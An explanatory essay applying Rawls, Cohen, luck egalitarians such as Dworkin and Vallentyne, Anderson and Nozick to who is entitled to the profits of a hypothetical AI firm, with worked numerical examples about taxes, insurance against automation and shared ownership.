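The difference principle allows incentives because talented people would otherwise do less. The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked why they would do less. His *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1992) discusses Britain's 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of such cuts argue that high earners will work harder if they keep more, and that the poor will benefit.

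Cohen compares this with a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child won't be returned unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. The argument may be good advice to the parents, but the kidnapper can't decently make it to them, because the kidnapper makes the second step true. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply the same test to taxes. A rich person who tells a poor person that higher taxes would reduce output is predicting their own behavior, and must be able to justify that behavior. A rich person who accepts the difference principle can't appeal to desert, and must believe that inequality is just only when the poor need it. But the poor need it only because the rich person refuses to work as hard for less.

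Cohen concluded that if everyone in a society accepted the difference principle, "high fliers would forgo incentives" (quoted in the legal philosophy blog Ratio Juris, 2011). He did not object to extra pay for unusually unpleasant work, since it only makes up for a burden, and he let people give some extra weight to their own interests. His argument also does not imply that governments should refuse to pay incentives when talented people hold out for them. A contributor to Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009) recalls telling Cohen that the difference principle was really a compromise with injustice, and says Cohen agreed.

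Rawls answers that his principles apply to basic institutions and not directly to private choices. A church need not elect its bishops, and parents need not treat their children according to the difference principle. Firms may also run their internal affairs as they like, within the limits of just laws. Rawls wants this division of labor because public rules must be simple enough for people to follow and check, and no tax office can tell whether a surgeon would have done the same work for half the pay. Once taxes and schools are fair, people can pursue their own goals without calculating how each decision affects the poor.

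Cohen replied that Rawls had singled out basic institutions because they affect people's lives so deeply, and that widespread habits of bargaining over pay do too. This seems right as a point about ethics, but Rawls's answer is stronger as a point about law, because a state that forced people to be generous in choosing their work would need something like the tax on ability that Rawls rejects.

Rawls and Cohen can reach different conclusions about a lab's founders. Suppose a founder would happily do the job for $1 million a year but holds out for a stake worth $1 billion. If the law is just and allows it, Rawls has no complaint about the founder's private choice, though he would want taxes to recover as much of the excess as possible. Cohen would say that a founder who claims to care about the worst off should take the $1 million or give the rest away. His argument is especially strong against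 founders who say they are building AI to benefit humanity.

If Anthropic's seven founders split their $150 billion stake equally, each would have about $21 billion. A 50% tax above $10 billion, like the one in the Gates example, would take about $5.7 billion from each. Rawls would ask whether knowing about that tax would have stopped them from founding the company, and it is hard to believe that it would have.

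The size of the rent also depends on Cohen's question. The sample firm needed $0.4 trillion a year because its investors wanted an expected return of 10%. If they had accepted 3%, $0.12 trillion would have been enough, and the rent would have been $2.88 trillion. Some of the 10% compensates investors for the risk of losing everything, but the rest may just be what wealthy people know they can get.

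### Spreading ownership before the profits arrive

A tax on rent takes money after owners have earned it, and Rawls came to think that justice requires acting earlier. Many readers had assumed that capitalism with a generous welfare state would satisfy his principles. He later called this a misunderstanding he had helped to cause, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Property-Owning Democracy*.

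In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls argues that welfare-state capitalism lets a small class own nearly all productive property and tops up the incomes of those who have too little. Even if nobody falls into poverty, the owners dominate the economy and much of politics, and some people may come to depend on welfare and withdraw from public life. Rawls preferred a property-owning democracy, an idea he took from the economist James Meade, which spreads capital, education and skills widely at the start of each period so that people can support themselves as equals. To keep ownership spread out, he suggests a progressive tax on what each person inherits or receives as a gift. He thinks a just society might not need a progressive income tax.

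In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Sam Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, apply this idea to AI and call the approach predistribution. They argue that by the time AI has made redistribution necessary, its owners may be powerful enough to avoid taxes, and workers who are no longer needed may be too weak to make them pay. So they think neither a universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) nor a windfall clause is enough. They would rather give people computing power, training and shares early on. For example, a national fund could hold stakes in AI companies, and a trucking company seeking approval for driverless trucks could give shares to its former drivers.

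Rawls thought that either property-owning democracy or a liberal form of socialism, with competitive markets and free elections, could satisfy his principles, and he left the choice between them to each country's history and traditions. Norway doesn't fit the argument for property-owning democracy well, because it taxes oil profits at 78% as companies earn them. Its example shows that a determined government can redistribute enormous rents.

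If a public fund had put up half of the sample firm's original $1 trillion, it would now receive $1.5 trillion a year. Buying the same half after the firm succeeded would cost $15 trillion. But the early stake had a three-in-four chance of becoming worthless. The founders also might not have sold it at cost, because a one-in-four chance of being worth $15 trillion made it worth $3.75 trillion on average. Predistribution therefore requires a government either to risk public money or to make companies hand over shares cheaply, which companies will resist.

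Transformative AI would also weaken one half of Rawls's plan. He counted education and skills among the assets that make people independent, but if machines do most paid work, a good education may no longer provide an income. People would then need to own some of the machines, or the land and chips the machines depend on.

### Rawls's principles and the design of AI

Iason Gabriel, a researcher at the AI lab DeepMind, argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that Rawls's principles apply to AI systems themselves. He says AI has become part of society's basic institutions and that algorithms deeply affect people's lives by helping decide who gets bail, a loan or welfare payments. He concludes that people deserve an explanation of such systems that they can understand and publicly debate.

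He also argues that, under the difference principle, an AI system that has become part of a core economic practice should do as much for the worst off as any alternative design would. Taxing the developer later isn't enough, because the design may already have harmed people in ways that money can't repair. Rawls counts the social conditions for self-respect among the primary goods, and a benefits system that treats every applicant as a suspect damages those conditions however much it pays out.

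Rawls suggested that a society could roughly satisfy the difference principle by adjusting a few instruments, such as the amount of income exempt from tax, rather than by testing every policy in this way. Comparing each AI system with all its possible alternatives would be far harder, and engineers could rarely show that they had found the best one. It is easier to use Gabriel's standard to rule out systems that clearly make the poorest worse off.

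### Political liberty comes first

Rawls's first principle guarantees citizens the formal right to vote and also requires that those with similar ability and motivation have a roughly equal chance of influencing policy, whatever their wealth. He guarantees this equal chance only for the political liberties, because public debate has limited room and rich people can crowd others out of it. Rawls doubts that the difference principle alone would prevent this, so he supports public funding of elections, limits on campaign contributions and, where necessary, taxes whose only purpose is to break up large fortunes.

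This means that for AI companies, the number of people who receive the profit matters, as well as how much of it the state takes. Suppose the government takes all $2.6 trillion of the sample firm's rent. If ten people own the firm, each still receives $40 billion a year. If 40 million people own it equally, each receives $10,000. Under the difference principle, these arrangements are equally good if the poorest do equally well in both. The first principle may forbid the ten-owner arrangement, even if those owners would invest more boldly and leave the poorest with more money.

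Taxes also can't remove the influence that comes from controlling the technology. A company that lost all its economic rent to taxes would still decide how its models answer questions about elections. Rawls accepts some regulation of the press to give citizens fairer access to it, as long as the rules do not restrict what anyone may say. Such rules are hard to write for a chatbot, because almost any change a regulator might want would be a change to what it says.

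## Luck egalitarianism and the winners and losers of AI

Suppose two people each earn $25,000 a year. One earned far more as a translator until AI took over most of the work. The other turned down better jobs to spend more time surfing. In its original form, Rawls's difference principle gives both the same claim to help, because that claim depends on how little they have, regardless of why.

Luck egalitarians would help the translator but might not help the surfer. Richard Arneson, who helped develop the view, describes its aim in *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) as removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. The view builds on Rawls's claim that class and talent are morally arbitrary, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* reports that some commentators think it is a mistake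 to call him a luck egalitarian.

### Equal shares on a desert island

The view grew out of *What Is Equality? Part 2: Equality of Resources*, which Ronald Dworkin published in 1981. He imagines shipwrecked people who want to divide an uninhabited island fairly. Each gets the same number of clamshells, and they bid for the land and everything else on it. The result should pass what Dworkin calls the envy test, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's bundle than their own. (Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, argues that Dworkin misunderstood how auctions work and that they have no conceptual connection with the envy test.)

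The castaways then start to farm, trade and gamble, and some get richer than others. Lecture notes from Pomona College (2023) give the example of two professors who play the same casino game, which one wins and the other loses. The loser would rather have the winner's chips, but Dworkin still counts the two as equal because they started with equal resources and took the same gamble.

Dworkin classes the winner's gain as option luck, which he defines as "how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out." Option luck covers risks that a person should have anticipated and could have declined. All other luck, such as going blind because of a genetic condition, is brute luck. He thinks justice requires compensation for bad brute luck but not for bad option luck.

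In 1989 articles, Arneson and G. A. Cohen kept the distinction between choice and luck but disagreed with Dworkin about what to equalize. Dworkin had chosen resources. Arneson preferred opportunity for welfare, and Cohen preferred access to advantage, which includes both welfare and resources. If the translator receives enough money to replace the lost income but misses the work badly, Arneson and Cohen would count the unhappiness as a further loss, while Dworkin would look at the translator's resources. Cohen made an exception for burdens that people wouldn't give up if they could, such as the guilt that comes with a religious belief.

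### When losing a skill is bad luck

A student who starts training as a translator today has had plenty of warning about AI. Vallentyne (2002), in *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*, explains why a warning alone does not turn a loss into option luck. He imagines two travelers in a storm who can stop or go on, with the same chance of being struck by lightning either way. They know the risk, but a strike is still brute luck because their choice doesn't affect it. A loss is option luck only if the person could have foreseen it and done something reasonable about it.

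Someone who trained as a translator in 2005 could hardly have foreseen the collapse in translators' pay. Arneson gives a similar example of a person who develops a taste for long drives when gas is cheap and has good reason to think it will stay cheap. The driver chose the hobby but not the later jump in gas prices, just as the translator chose the career but not the fall in pay.

Today's student can foresee the loss but may not be able to avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a farmer who must choose between a 75% chance of losing the crop to cold and a 70% chance of losing it to a flood. If the farmer takes the first option and the crop freezes, most of the loss is brute luck, because the alternative was nearly as bad. If translation has a 75% chance of losing its value to AI and accounting has a 70% chance, one could say that a student who picks translation is responsible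 for five of the 75 percentage points, or a fifteenth of the loss. For a loss of $40,000 a year, that is about $2,700. Vallentyne doubts that anyone can find a good general formula for this. But the more jobs AI threatens, the less a worker gains by choosing differently, and the harder it is to blame those who chose badly.

Dworkin also treats a decision not to insure as a gamble, so critics might say that translators should have protected themselves by buying shares in AI companies. Suppose a translator bought $5,000 of these shares and they rose tenfold. At a 10% return, the $50,000 would bring in $5,000 a year, an eighth of the income the translator lost. People with little money could not have insured themselves this way.

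Two people can make equally sensible choices and get very different results. In one of Vallentyne's examples, Smith and Jones each choose between two options that both reasonably seem worth 60. Smith's turns out to be worth 100 and Jones's nothing. Vallentyne counts Smith's extra 40 and Jones's missing 60 as brute luck, since neither could have foreseen them. Equalizing that luck means moving 50 from Smith to Jones. An electrician and a translator who left school in the same year could be in the same position if AI makes one's skills far more valuable than the other's.

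None of this gives translators a right to their old income. Like the difference principle, luck egalitarianism compares people with one another, not with their own past, so a cleaner who earns less than a translator through worse luck has a stronger claim. Part of the translator's old income may have come from a gift for languages, which was good brute luck.

### When backing the winner is good luck

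The sample firm's first investors deliberately took a gamble with a three-in-four chance of losing everything. Their gain is option luck by Dworkin's definition, so they seem free to keep the whole $3 trillion a year.

But very few people could have made this bet. A one-in-four chance of $3 trillion a year is worth $7.5 trillion to an investor who wants a 10% return, and it cost $1 trillion. Almost anyone with the money and the opportunity would have accepted, so most people who stayed out must have lacked one or the other. If the 100 million poorest people in the country could have put in $10,000 each, they would have funded the entire firm, and each would now receive $30,000 a year. Dworkin defends gains and losses from choices that people make from an equal starting position, which these investors did not have.

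The investors might reply that the odds looked much worse at the time. If so, some of the supposed rent was really payment for risk. If they say instead that nobody expected profits of $3 trillion, the unexpected part is brute luck, like Smith's extra 40. They can keep the rent as option luck only if they foresaw it and other people could have made the same bet but declined. Some cases do meet these conditions. For example, an engineer who turned down shares in an AI company for a higher salary has no complaint against a colleague who took the shares.

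Investors also start with different amounts of money, some of it inherited. Since nobody chooses their parents, a fortune that grew from an inheritance is partly due to brute luck, however well its owner invested it.

A founder's hard work is also difficult to separate from luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Adam, who has little talent and makes little effort, and Beatrice, who has a lot of talent and works hard. If Adam would have worked just as hard with Beatrice's talent, it seems unfair to pay her more for her effort. But if everything with lucky causes counts as luck, nobody is responsible for anything, and luck egalitarians would have to make everyone equally well off. Most of them want to hold people responsible for some choices, but they disagree about which ones.

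The bet also hurt people who took no part in it. Dworkin says that people should pay the price of the lives they choose, "measured in what others give up," and workers who lose their jobs to AI give up a great deal. But Dworkin measures what others give up by market prices, and people lose customers and jobs to ordinary competition all the time.

In an article for the Social Market Foundation, the political theorist Tom Parr imagines two identical start-ups, one of which grows by hiring people and the other by buying machines. He thinks it would be unfair to tax the second more heavily for not hiring people, since the same reasoning would justify taxing anyone who could have started a profitable firm but didn't. His example is less convincing when a firm dismisses existing workers. Still, luck egalitarians don't need to show that automating firms have done anything wrong. In their view, the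 workers have a claim because of their bad luck, and everyone who has had good luck should help to meet it, including landowners and chip designers who replaced nobody.

### Whether winners may keep a fair bet

Suppose everyone had the same chance to invest. Two equally rich people study the field with equal care and invest the same amount, each in a different AI lab. One lab succeeds and the other fails. Both people chose to gamble, but they had no choice over which lab would win.

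Some luck egalitarians therefore think that inequality from option luck is as unjust as any other kind. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, argues that nobody should have to take responsibility for being lucky or unlucky. People who hold this view need not want the government to confiscate winnings. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, for example, points out that inequality from gambling can be bad even if it is better overall to let the results stand once people have gambled.

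Dworkin replies that people who avoid risk get safety by giving up the chance of a large gain. If they could share the winners' gains, they would have the safety without giving anything up. This is a good answer to someone who kept their money in the bank, but a weaker one to the investor who took the same risk as the winners and lost. That investor could, however, have put half the money into each lab.

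Vallentyne takes a position in between. He thinks a government may tax the winners of a lottery to help people who lost everything on it, as long as it announces the tax before anyone buys a ticket, so that everyone knows what they are betting on. He thinks justice requires such a tax when it would improve everyone's prospects at the outset, as it might if people dislike risk and the tax costs little to administer. He is much more doubtful about taxing bets people have already made, and Rawls similarly objected to surprise rules.

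### The slavery of the talented

Talent is brute luck too, but Dworkin's auction covers only the island's natural resources. The castaways could also auction everyone's labor, so that each person had an equal claim on everyone's working time. Dworkin rejected this because he thought it would enslave the talented.

Suppose a surgeon's time is worth $300 an hour and a cleaner's is worth $20, and each could work 60 hours a week. Together their time is worth $19,200, and an equal split gives each a claim to $9,600. The cleaner can take the whole week off and still have $8,400 to spend. The surgeon owes the cleaner that $8,400 and must operate for 28 hours a week before earning anything for herself. If she wanted to paint instead, she couldn't pay. Rawls rejected a tax on ability for much the same reason.

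A lecturer at Pomona College (2017) asks why a surgeon shouldn't pay extra to spend her time on something less useful to others, when people who want an apartment in a popular neighborhood must pay more because other people want it too. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) also disputes Dworkin's claim that the auction would enslave the talented in particular, and concludes that without this claim egalitarians cannot justify the remaining inequality between the talented and the untalented.

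Whichever side is right about surgeons, the worry does not protect the sample firm's shareholders. Their dividends arrive whether or not they work, so they can pay a large tax on them without giving up an hour of free time. (A model has no free time to lose either, but whether its abilities are like human talents is a separate question.)

### Insurance against AI

Dworkin proposed an imaginary insurance market instead of an auction of talent. He asked what insurance people would have bought against low earning power if they had known how common it was but not whether they would have it. The government would then collect the premiums as taxes and pay the claims as benefits. He later used the same idea to defend a progressive inheritance tax, which Clayton discusses in a review of his work.

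Parr (2022), in *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, applies Dworkin's hypothetical insurance method to people who lose their jobs to machines. In his fair market, everyone has the same amount to spend and can buy the same policies on the same terms. Buyers know the average risk but not their own, and both buyers and insurers know the policies' costs and effects. Unlike the people behind Rawls's veil, the buyers know their own tastes and how much they dislike risk, so they may want different policies. No government could find out what each person would have bought, so Parr mentions Dworkin's suggestion of basing policy on what the average buyer would have bought.

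Suppose everyone earns $60,000, and AI will cut the income of one person in five to $20,000. If premiums fund only payouts, each dollar of cover costs 20 cents. If they must also fund administration and make up for some people working less once they have cover, each dollar might cost 25 cents. The table shows how much cover people with logarithmic utility would buy, and what they would have left after paying the premium.

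| | Cover bought | Income if the skill keeps its value | Income if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| 20 cents per dollar of cover | $40,000 | $52,000 | $52,000 |
| 25 cents per dollar of cover | $26,700 | $53,300 | $40,000 |

At the higher price, people would accept some risk. Vallentyne uses similar reasoning against compensating for all brute luck. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of nothing, and equalizing the results would cost so much that everyone ended up with 10. He thinks justice would forbid equalizing, because it would make everyone's prospects far worse.

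Workers can't insure one another well if AI cuts most of their incomes at once. If everyone earned $60,000 and four in five would lose $40,000 a year, full cover would cost each worker $32,000 and leave them with $28,000. Insurance can do better only if it includes the people who gain, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's argument for taxing AI's winners. In a group of 100 people, 80 might fall to $20,000, 19 stay at $60,000 and one, who owns the AI, make $10 million. If they had agreed to pool their incomes before knowing who would be who, each would have $127,400.

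Dworkin didn't think people would insure that heavily. He argued that nobody would buy cover against failing to get the best-paid jobs (Pomona College, 2019). Almost everyone would make a claim, so the premium would be nearly as large as the payout, and the few people able to earn a top salary would have to take the top job to pay it. Neither reason applies well here. The owner's income is so large that sharing it makes the other 99 much richer, and the owner can pay the premium out of profits without working. Buyers would still limit their cover so that the owner keeps enough to make building the AI worthwhile.

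Parr focuses more on what the insurance would provide. He expects people to choose retraining and policies that create jobs as well as unemployment benefits, because they value work for its skills, company and social standing as well as its pay. He also expects a basic income to be popular. He thinks the difference principle often can't settle whether a government should spend on benefits or retraining, because it includes no way to weigh income against a good position. Insurance bases the choice on what people themselves would buy. It also avoids the claim that work is part of a good life, which some people reject.

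Parr doubts that many buyers would want a tax to slow automation, unless automation became far faster than when he wrote, because they would give up the cheaper goods and better working conditions that machines make possible. Parr (2022), in *Automation, Unemployment, and Taxation*, concludes that we can embrace automation if we create new jobs for those who lose theirs. His Social Market Foundation article considers a narrower tax on machines that do a job no better than people, such as self-checkouts, but he thinks governments can rarely tell which machines those are. He would rather raise corporation tax on all firms.

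These proposals assume there will be new jobs. In the same article, Parr says it is probably a mistake to expect long-term mass unemployment. If AI did most paid work, retraining would prepare people for jobs that didn't exist, and sensible buyers would want cash or shares instead. A tax on rent alone would also discourage less investment than the corporation tax Parr prefers.

### Scarce jobs as common property

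The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs gave a different argument for a basic income in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He thought of jobs as scarce resources, like the land on Dworkin's island. Many jobs pay more than employers need to pay to fill them, and people who would do them for less can't get them. Those who have the jobs therefore earn a rent. Van Parijs argued that everyone has an equal claim to scarce resources, so the government should tax this rent and share it among everybody, including surfers who don't want a job, because they leave their share of the jobs for other people. Rawls disagreed and suggested counting extra leisure as a benefit, so that people who surf all day would have to support themselves.

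Suppose 100 people share 80 jobs that pay $50,000, and enough of them would work for $30,000. The rent is $20,000 a job, or $1.6 million in total, which is $16,000 for each of the 100 people. If AI leaves only ten jobs at the same pay, the total rent would be at most $500,000, or $5,000 each, even if people were willing to do those jobs for nothing.

But Van Parijs's reasoning does not apply only to jobs. The first investors' shares in the sample firm were also scarce, and many more people would have wanted them at that price than could get them. If holders of scarce jobs should share their rent, it is hard to see why holders of scarce shares shouldn't. The usual complaint about the surfers, that they live off other people's work, would also be weaker if machines did most of the work.

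### Anderson's critique

Elizabeth Anderson thought luck egalitarians had lost sight of why equality matters. She opens *What is the Point of Equality?* (1999) by wondering whether their work could have embarrassed egalitarians any more if conservatives had secretly written it. Her examples include Van Parijs's surfers and Dworkin's envy test, which feeds the suspicion that egalitarians are simply envious.

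Anderson's main objections are that luck egalitarians abandon people who make bad choices and insult the people they do help. On a strict reading of the theory, a translator who ignored ten years of warnings and spent all their savings may have no claim to anything. To qualify for help, people must show that their talents are worth little, and Anderson imagines a government writing to tell them so. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff worries about the "shameful revelations" this would require. The shame might be smaller if AI made most people's skills less valuable at the same time, because a payment to everyone would not reveal anything about anyone's ability.

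Anderson's alternative, which she calls democratic equality, requires that everyone be able to take part in society and politics as an equal. She would help the careless translator as well as the careful one. Doing so could require a lot of redistribution, but she does not object to unequal wealth in itself.

Luck egalitarians have replied to Anderson in several ways. Christiano (1999) says that they need not accept her description of them. Arneson moved to a view on which helping people matters more the worse off they are and the more they deserve it, so a careless person in desperate need can still have a strong claim. Fleurbaey wants a guaranteed minimum even for people harmed by risks they chose to take, such as a motorcyclist badly hurt while riding without a helmet. Dworkin's defenders would call that charity and say that nobody else should have to pay for the motorcyclist's risk.

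Critics also find Anderson's view too permissive about large fortunes. Suppose $1 trillion a year of the sample firm's rent were enough to let everyone live as an equal, and the other $1.6 trillion could go to either cleaners or shareholders without changing anyone's standing. Anderson would have no reason of justice to prefer the cleaners, but luck egalitarians would. In practice, $1.6 trillion a year going to a few people would probably buy them enough political influence to threaten other people's standing.

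Her concern with standing is more persuasive against Vallentyne, who wants to equalize people's prospects at the start of life, not how their luck turns out. The philosopher Brian Barry imagines a caste society that assigns babies to castes by a fair lottery. Everyone starts with the same chances, but the society still seems deeply unjust. Vallentyne admits that common sense is on Barry's side, but replies that caste systems usually waste talent and cause resentment, which makes everyone's prospects worse. His reply would be weaker if AI did most of the work, because a society divided into people who own AI and people who don't would then waste much less talent.

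## Nozick's entitlement theory and the developers' claim

Rawls and the luck egalitarians start with an idea of who should have what, and would redistribute money until people's holdings fit it. Nozick thought we should ask how people got what they have.

### Three principles

Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*, the seventh chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, builds his entitlement theory from three principles:

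- Justice in acquisition covers how someone may come to own a thing that nobody owned before.
- Justice in transfer covers how ownership may pass from one person to another, for example by sale or gift but not by fraud.
- Rectification covers what to do about holdings that people gained by breaking the other two principles.

For Nozick, a distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold in it (p. 151). Valid reasoning from true premises leads only to true conclusions, and he thinks just steps from a just starting point likewise lead only to just results. But the steps must actually have happened. A thief isn't entitled to the money he stole merely because his victims could have given it to him (pp. 151–152).

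Nozick left the details of all three principles open. He also accepted a Lockean proviso, which says that taking something into private ownership must not leave others worse off than a stated baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* treats the missing details as a serious problem, since Nozick never explains why getting something in the right way gives a person rights over it.

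### Why history matters

Nozick calls his principles historical and contrasts them with end-state principles, which judge a distribution only by who has how much. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with three possible sets of incomes for the same three people.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| Second set | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
| Third set | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

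Someone who wants the highest total picks the second set. An egalitarian picks the first, and so does the difference principle, because the lowest income in that set is higher than the lowest in either of the others. Now suppose that in the second set A is B's slave and C is the overseer, in the first B and C exploit A in much the same way for one week a month, and in the third A is free. Most people would want to know this before choosing. The example is a weaker objection to Rawls than to a pure egalitarian, because Rawls's first principle rules out slavery before anyone compares incomes.

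A principle can look at the past and still be patterned, meaning it ties people's shares to some characteristic, such as merit, effort or need (p. 156). Luck egalitarianism is patterned because it ties shares to people's choices. Under Nozick's theory, people can get their holdings from wages, gambling wins, gifts or interest on loans, so the overall result fits no pattern (p. 157). He summarizes the theory as "From each as they choose, to each as they are chosen" (p. 160).

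### Wilt Chamberlain and the subscribers

Nozick's best-known argument against patterns is about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain (pp. 160–163).

1. Start from whatever distribution seems just, such as equal shares for everyone. Nozick calls it D1.
2. If D1 is just, people are entitled to their shares, and that includes spending them as they like.
3. Chamberlain's contract gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket to his team's home games. Over a season a million people come, and each of them drops 25 cents into a box with his name on it.
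4. People who stay away still have the shares they had before. They had no claim on the fans' money under D1, so they can't acquire one just because the fans hand it to Chamberlain.
5. Chamberlain now has $250,000, more than anyone else. This new distribution, D2, came from a just starting point by just steps, so it is just too.

The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) points out that everyone who buys a ticket thinks the game is worth the extra 25 cents. But the resulting distribution, D2, no longer fits the original pattern. To restore the pattern, a government would have to stop the fans from paying Chamberlain or take the money from him afterwards, and keep doing so for as long as people went on trading.

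The same argument applies to the sample firm. Suppose 3 billion people each pay $1,200 a year to use its AI, and the service costs $200 a year per subscriber to run. The firm makes $1,000 per subscriber, or $3 trillion a year. All the subscribers think the service is worth the price, and everyone else keeps what they had. By Nozick's reasoning, the owners are entitled to the whole $3 trillion.

Only about $133 of each subscriber's $1,000 was necessary to get the firm built, and the other $867 is rent, but this makes no difference to Nozick's argument. Chamberlain might have been willing to play for five cents a ticket, and Nozick sets aside whether Chamberlain is "gouging" the team's owners (p. 161).

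### Taxes and forced labor

Nozick's other argument against patterns concerns taxes. "Taxation of earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor," he writes (p. 169). Suppose a nurse works 40 hours a week and pays a quarter of her wages in tax. Nozick thinks this is like making her work ten hours a week for someone else's purposes. The Fraser Institute notes that he claims the two are morally equivalent, not identical.

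He adds that even people who favor such taxes would object to forcing unemployed hippies to work for the needy. He compares someone who works extra hours to pay for a movie with someone who would rather watch the sunset, which is free (p. 170). The tax takes part of the moviegoer's extra pay and leaves the sunset watcher alone. Nozick asks why the government may take the moviegoer's money if it may not take the sunset watcher's free time.

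One objection is that people can avoid the tax by earning only enough for their basic needs. Nozick replies that the government is using the threat of force to limit them to either paying the tax or earning only that much. Moore (2021), in *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft*, defends Nozick's comparison with a series of cases. In one case, described in the Mises Institute's *Taxation and Forced Labor*, someone on an island would have to work extra hours to support a person who can't work. Moore thinks it would be kind to help but wrong to force someone to do so.

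Whether that is right depends on which rights people have to begin with, as lecture notes in Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018) point out. If everyone has a right to the necessities of life, a tax that provides them violates nobody's rights. Moore's case will not persuade anyone who thinks the person who can't work has such a right.

The comparison with forced labor, like Dworkin's worry about enslaving the talented, fits wages better than dividends. Suppose the nurse invests $10,000, which took her 250 hours to earn, in the sample firm. If the firm succeeds, she receives $30,000 a year, and a tax on the firm's whole rent would leave her with $4,000.

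Nozick tried to cover such cases by including the "seizure of profits" in his argument. He says that people who take the results of someone's actions decide what purposes those actions serve, and so become "a part owner of you" (p. 172). Behind this is the idea of self-ownership, which Cohen calls the foundational claim of libertarianism in *Nozick on Appropriation*. In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (1986), Cohen explains that self-owners have the rights over themselves that a slaveholder has over a slave.

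But a tax on rent doesn't tell the nurse what to do, and she would still have invested if she had known about the tax, so it is hard to see how the tax makes anyone part owner of her. She can still object that the government is taking her property, but that objection depends on showing that the rent was hers, and the comparison with forced labor doesn't help with that.

### Talents, manna and machines

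Nozick agrees with Rawls that nobody deserves their natural talents, but he denies that this makes the talents, or what people earn with them, the property of everyone. Nobody deserves their two healthy kidneys either, and few people conclude that society owns them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg had already separated desert from entitlement. *Nozick, Distributive Justice, and the Difference between Entitlement and Desert* describes being entitled to something, such as an office or a prize, as meeting a sufficient condition for it. A runner who wins because the favorite trips may not deserve the medal, but is entitled to it.

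Nozick also objects to Rawls's idea of talents as a common asset, because he thinks it treats talented people as means to other people's ends. Rawls rejected utilitarianism because it makes some people bear losses so that others can gain more, as if they were all parts of one person. Nozick thinks that taxing people for the sake of any overall distribution makes the same mistake, because there is no larger being that gains from the sacrifice, "only individual people" (p. 33).

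Nozick objects that Rawls's veil of ignorance excludes entitlements before the discussion starts. In one of his examples, students have taken their exams but don't yet know their grades, which run from 0 to 100, and must agree on how to share grades out. They can't agree that everyone should get the grade they earned, because nobody knows who would gain from that.

Nozick says that people behind the veil of ignorance treat wealth as if it were manna, the food that falls from heaven in the Bible. *Does 'manna from heaven' matter for theories of justice?* reports that he thought the difference principle would be plausible if goods arrived this way and nobody had a special claim to them (p. 198). But people make things, and he holds that whoever makes something, after paying for the materials and the help, is entitled to it (p. 160).

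Goods that machines make without human workers look more like manna. If explorers found an automated factory running on an empty island, with no trace of its builders, its products would be manna in every way that matters to Nozick. He accepts that the usual theories of distributive justice might suit goods that appear from nowhere (p. 160).

But the sample firm's machines have owners who put up $1 trillion and people who designed them. Nozick imagines a small version of this case, in which he lives in a socialist society, melts down some of his possessions to build a machine, and gives philosophy lectures to people in return for turning its handle (pp. 162–163). He concludes that a socialist society would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults." If the machine needed no one to turn its handle, the builder's claim would be stronger, because no worker could claim to have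 helped make the products.

Cohen replies that people don't create anything from nothing, so everything they own contains materials that once belonged to nobody. He thinks the earth's raw resources are morally like manna, which justice requires people to share equally, so his view is stricter than Rawls's. Raw materials and land probably make up a small part of an AI system's value today. They would matter much more if land became the main limit on growth, as Korinek and Stiglitz think it might in the long run.

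The builders' claim also looks weaker over time. If the firm's machines design and build their successors for fifty years, the original engineers and investors will have contributed very little directly to what the latest machines make. Nozick would not accept a time limit. He asks why people should be allowed to keep what others willingly pay them for any time at all, if they may not keep it indefinitely (p. 163). One answer is that patents already give inventors exclusive rights for a limited time.

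### The developers' case

The sample firm's owners can make a strong case on these terms. They bought their chips from willing sellers and paid their staff wages that the staff accepted. The investors took a three-in-four risk of losing everything. Nobody has to subscribe. If the service is worth an average of $5,000 a year to subscribers, they gain an average of $3,800 each, or $11.4 trillion a year in total, almost four times the owners' profit. As long as the firm did not use force to keep competitors out, which Nozick's principles forbid (p. 152), the owners can argue that they did nothing to anyone that would give that person a claim to their money.

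Nozick would not base the developers' claim on the $11.4 trillion. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that in a free society people receive roughly what others think their services are worth. Nozick agrees that this explains many payments but denies that payments must meet this standard, since people may also give money away for other reasons (p. 158).

Critics might say that luck largely determined which people had $1,200 to spend on a subscription. Nozick answers that if almost anyone would have bought a car from Henry Ford, it doesn't matter for Ford's earnings who happened to have the money (p. 158). This is a good reply if the subscribers got their money by luck, but it would not help if they had stolen it.

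### Cohen's objections

Cohen objects to the Chamberlain argument in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain: How Patterns Preserve Liberty*, partly because free exchanges from a just start can still harm people who took no part in them. One reason he gives for limiting how much anyone may own is to prevent "an unacceptable amount of power over others," as quoted in a 2005 post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera.

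A basketball player with $250,000 has little power over anyone, but the sample firm's owners would receive 2% of gross world product every year, and the firm might supply most of the world's skilled work. In his fourth step, Nozick says that people who stay out of the exchange keep what they had. A translator would keep the same savings after AI arrived, but would lose customers and might depend on the firm for most services.

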